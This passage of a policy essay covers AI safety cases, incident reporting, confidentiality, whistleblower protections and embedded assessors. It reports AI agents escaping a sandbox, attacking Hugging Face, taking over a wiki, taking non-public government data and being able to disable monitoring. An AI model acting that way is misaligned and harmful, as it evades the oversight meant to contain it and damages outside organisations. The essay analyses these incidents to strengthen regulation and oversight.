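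Arnold and Llerena list the questions an investigator would need to ask about the escape, including how hard it was to get out of the sandbox, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. The answers could change an estimate of risk a lot. Better engineering might solve the problem if the sandbox was carelessly built, but if the agents escaped a good one, every safety case that relies on sandboxes becomes less convincing.

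California is pursuing these questions with laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. LawAI wants the Office of Emergency Services to have its own power to demand records and testimony, tell a developer what to investigate, and examine the developer's systems with outside experts. Developers would have to keep the evidence for five years. These powers would help, but a company could still gain time by answering slowly. It would have a strong reason to answer quickly if it needed the agency's approval for a release.

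### What to publish

A safety case contains some information that could help an attacker. If testers find a way to get a model to explain how to make a virus more contagious, publishing the successful questions and answers would give attackers that explanation too. The company could instead publish how many questions the testers asked, who wrote them and how often the safeguards failed. An agency's biologists would still need to see the questions to judge whether they were hard enough.

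Similarly, the company can tell the public that it monitors its agents and what share of staged attacks its monitors caught, but tell only the agency which attacks they missed. Trade secrets are harder to separate from the safety argument, because a new training method may be both commercially valuable and the main reason the company thinks its model is trustworthy.

Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders request documents the government holds, which complicates confidential filing. California has therefore exempted incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports from its public records law, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. The public gets only an annual summary of incidents. The Office of Emergency Services can share incident reports with other parts of government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety.

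Those rules are too restrictive in one respect. LawAI points out that they bar the office from sharing incident reports with other developers exposed to the same failure. If one company reported a flaw in a sandbox that its competitors also used, the office couldn't send them the report. LawAI proposes confidential alerts, which would solve this without exposing how the flaw works to the public or to the competitors' models.

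Exempting disclosures from public records requests doesn't prevent theft. The Medicare agent took non-public data from a government server, and a collection of every developer's security weaknesses would be a much more attractive target. Officials could read the most dangerous material at the developer's offices and take away only their conclusions.

The main argument for wide publication is that most people who could find mistakes in a safety case don't work for the government. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, quickly began to analyse the Hugging Face attack from the public facts. Publication also protects people if an agency is too busy, or too friendly with the industry, to act on what it knows. A partial account can also mislead, as METR found when it compared the public and internal versions of Anthropic's risk report.

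The argument for confidentiality is that companies may investigate less, or write less down, if every embarrassing finding becomes public. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives them some reason to worry that looking for problems could produce evidence against them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general pointed to OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents could disable monitoring.

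Aviation partly avoids this by protecting people who report incidents from sanctions, and Herbosch suggests something similar for AI. This protection would make sense for near misses, where nobody outside the company is harmed and the regulator mainly wants to learn. It is harder to justify for an attack on another organisation, because the victim could lose its chance of compensation if the AI's owner reported the attack. Those incidents should become public once the victim has fixed the weakness.

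By default, a company should probably publish the claims, reasoning and main results of the safety case itself, and remove only specific evidence. It should state at each gap what kind of material it removed and whether the agency has seen it. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the company removed instructions for making a virus or an unfavorable test result.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

California's penalty of up to $1 million per violation covers unreported incidents as well as false statements. New York's maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the fine alone won't deter it much, though the embarrassment of losing the case might.

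A regulator that wants honest safety cases should ask for specific, dated facts and make a named executive sign them. If a company writes that its filters ran on 99.9% of conversations in March, an investigator can compare that with the logs. It is hard to prove that a company was wrong to call a risk "low" or a safeguard "robust", so larger fines wouldn't help with vague statements.

Investigators also need someone to tell them which logs to look at. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing risk who report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or certain managers and colleagues, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A large developer must also let them report such dangers internally and anonymously, and give them monthly updates on its response. Transformer's *SB 53 protects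 whistleblowers in AI* criticises the law for relying on an "ambiguously defined subset" of employees who may have to risk their careers.

Other Californian employees are protected when they report that their employer has broken a law, including SB 53. An engineer outside the risk team who reports something dangerous but legal may therefore have no protection under either rule. The narrow definition of an incident widens this gap, because a company that fails to report an escape may not have broken SB 53.

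Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. SB 53's whistleblower rules don't list journalists as recipients, so employees who want the law's protection have to report to officials or colleagues, who may not act.

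The EU's general whistleblower law has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026, but only for employees whose contracts fall under EU law, and many of the people who train frontier models work in the United States. A U.S. federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect Americans who report dangers to public safety or national security as well as violations of the law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and Congress hasn't passed it. Protecting people who report dangers would be especially useful while developers are legally required to report so few incidents.

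### Assessors inside the companies

An outside assessor's job is to look for problems, while a whistleblower has to decide to come forward. The EU's code recommends giving independent evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both went further and let assessors work inside the company. *An update on independent evaluators* describes Anthropic's arrangement, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's.

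| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | The assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

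Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR's broad access at Anthropic seems better for finding problems that nobody expected, because the team doesn't have to know in advance where to look. OpenAI's arrangement brings in four organisations with different skills, so one lenient assessor does less harm. But a danger could fall outside all of their scopes. If one assessor studied the monitoring and another studied the models' honesty, there might be no one checking whether a dishonest model could switch the monitoring off.

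"Confidential information" could cover almost everything inside an AI company, so OpenAI's right to redact looks wider than Anthropic's. The difference may be small in practice, given how much Anthropic removed from METR's October report on automated research. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor that hopes to keep its access may find it hard to refuse.

Bank examiners work for the state and have legal powers. METR has neither advantage, and a company that dislikes a voluntary assessor's findings may not renew the arrangement. A law could fix much of this by requiring assessors to send the agency an unredacted copy whenever they give the company a draft. The company could still remove secrets from the public version to protect them from competitors, but the agency would see what the company had removed.

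The government could also place its own staff inside frontier companies. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation do this, and that the centre receive at least $84 million a year. The companies wouldn't pay these officials' salaries, but some officials might hope to work there later, so the centre should probably move them between companies.

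### How far AI research is itself automated

Fist and colleagues mainly want the government to know how much AI research the models themselves are doing. This matters for a safety case because companies often rely on their staff to notice when something goes wrong.

Suppose a safety case says that engineers review half of the changes that AI agents make to the company's training software. In January, the agents make 1,000 changes a week and engineers review 500. By June, the agents make 10,000 a week and the same engineers still review 500. The share reviewed has fallen from 50% to 5%, though the review policy hasn't changed. An agency that received only the January safety case would still think that engineers reviewed half of the changes.

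Fist and colleagues propose that companies publish, among other things, how often people review or intervene in each type of task, how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. The last figure would help a regulator judge how much a safety case for a released model leaves out. Companies would also publish how the size of their research staff is changing and what their researchers think of the models.

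They don't want a law to require most of this. They would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave. They hope employees and industry bodies will persuade companies to publish the rest voluntarily, as AI companies did more often a few years ago. They think the commercial risk of publishing is manageable because the leading companies probably already know most of one another's general methods.

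Voluntary publication might be enough for scientists following the overall trend, but not for a regulator, because a company could stop publishing the share of work that people review just as that share fell towards zero. If a safety case relies on human review, the agency should be able to demand that figure, even if the public never sees it.

The US government has tried something similar. In January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it emergency powers over industry, to privately collect information about frontier AI development. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalized it.

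Two pending bills would bring back part of this. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, in addition to reporting regularly on internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Moran's office announced in June 2026, would require a report if an internal model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Read literally, "unprompted" excludes the most common case, in which a company tells its models to do the research and they do it well.

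Quarterly reports may also be too slow if automation speeds up. LawAI would therefore require a company to update California within 24 hours when a risk substantially exceeds the level it last reported. This rule can work only if the company's last report stated the level precisely enough for someone to notice when the risk has passed it.
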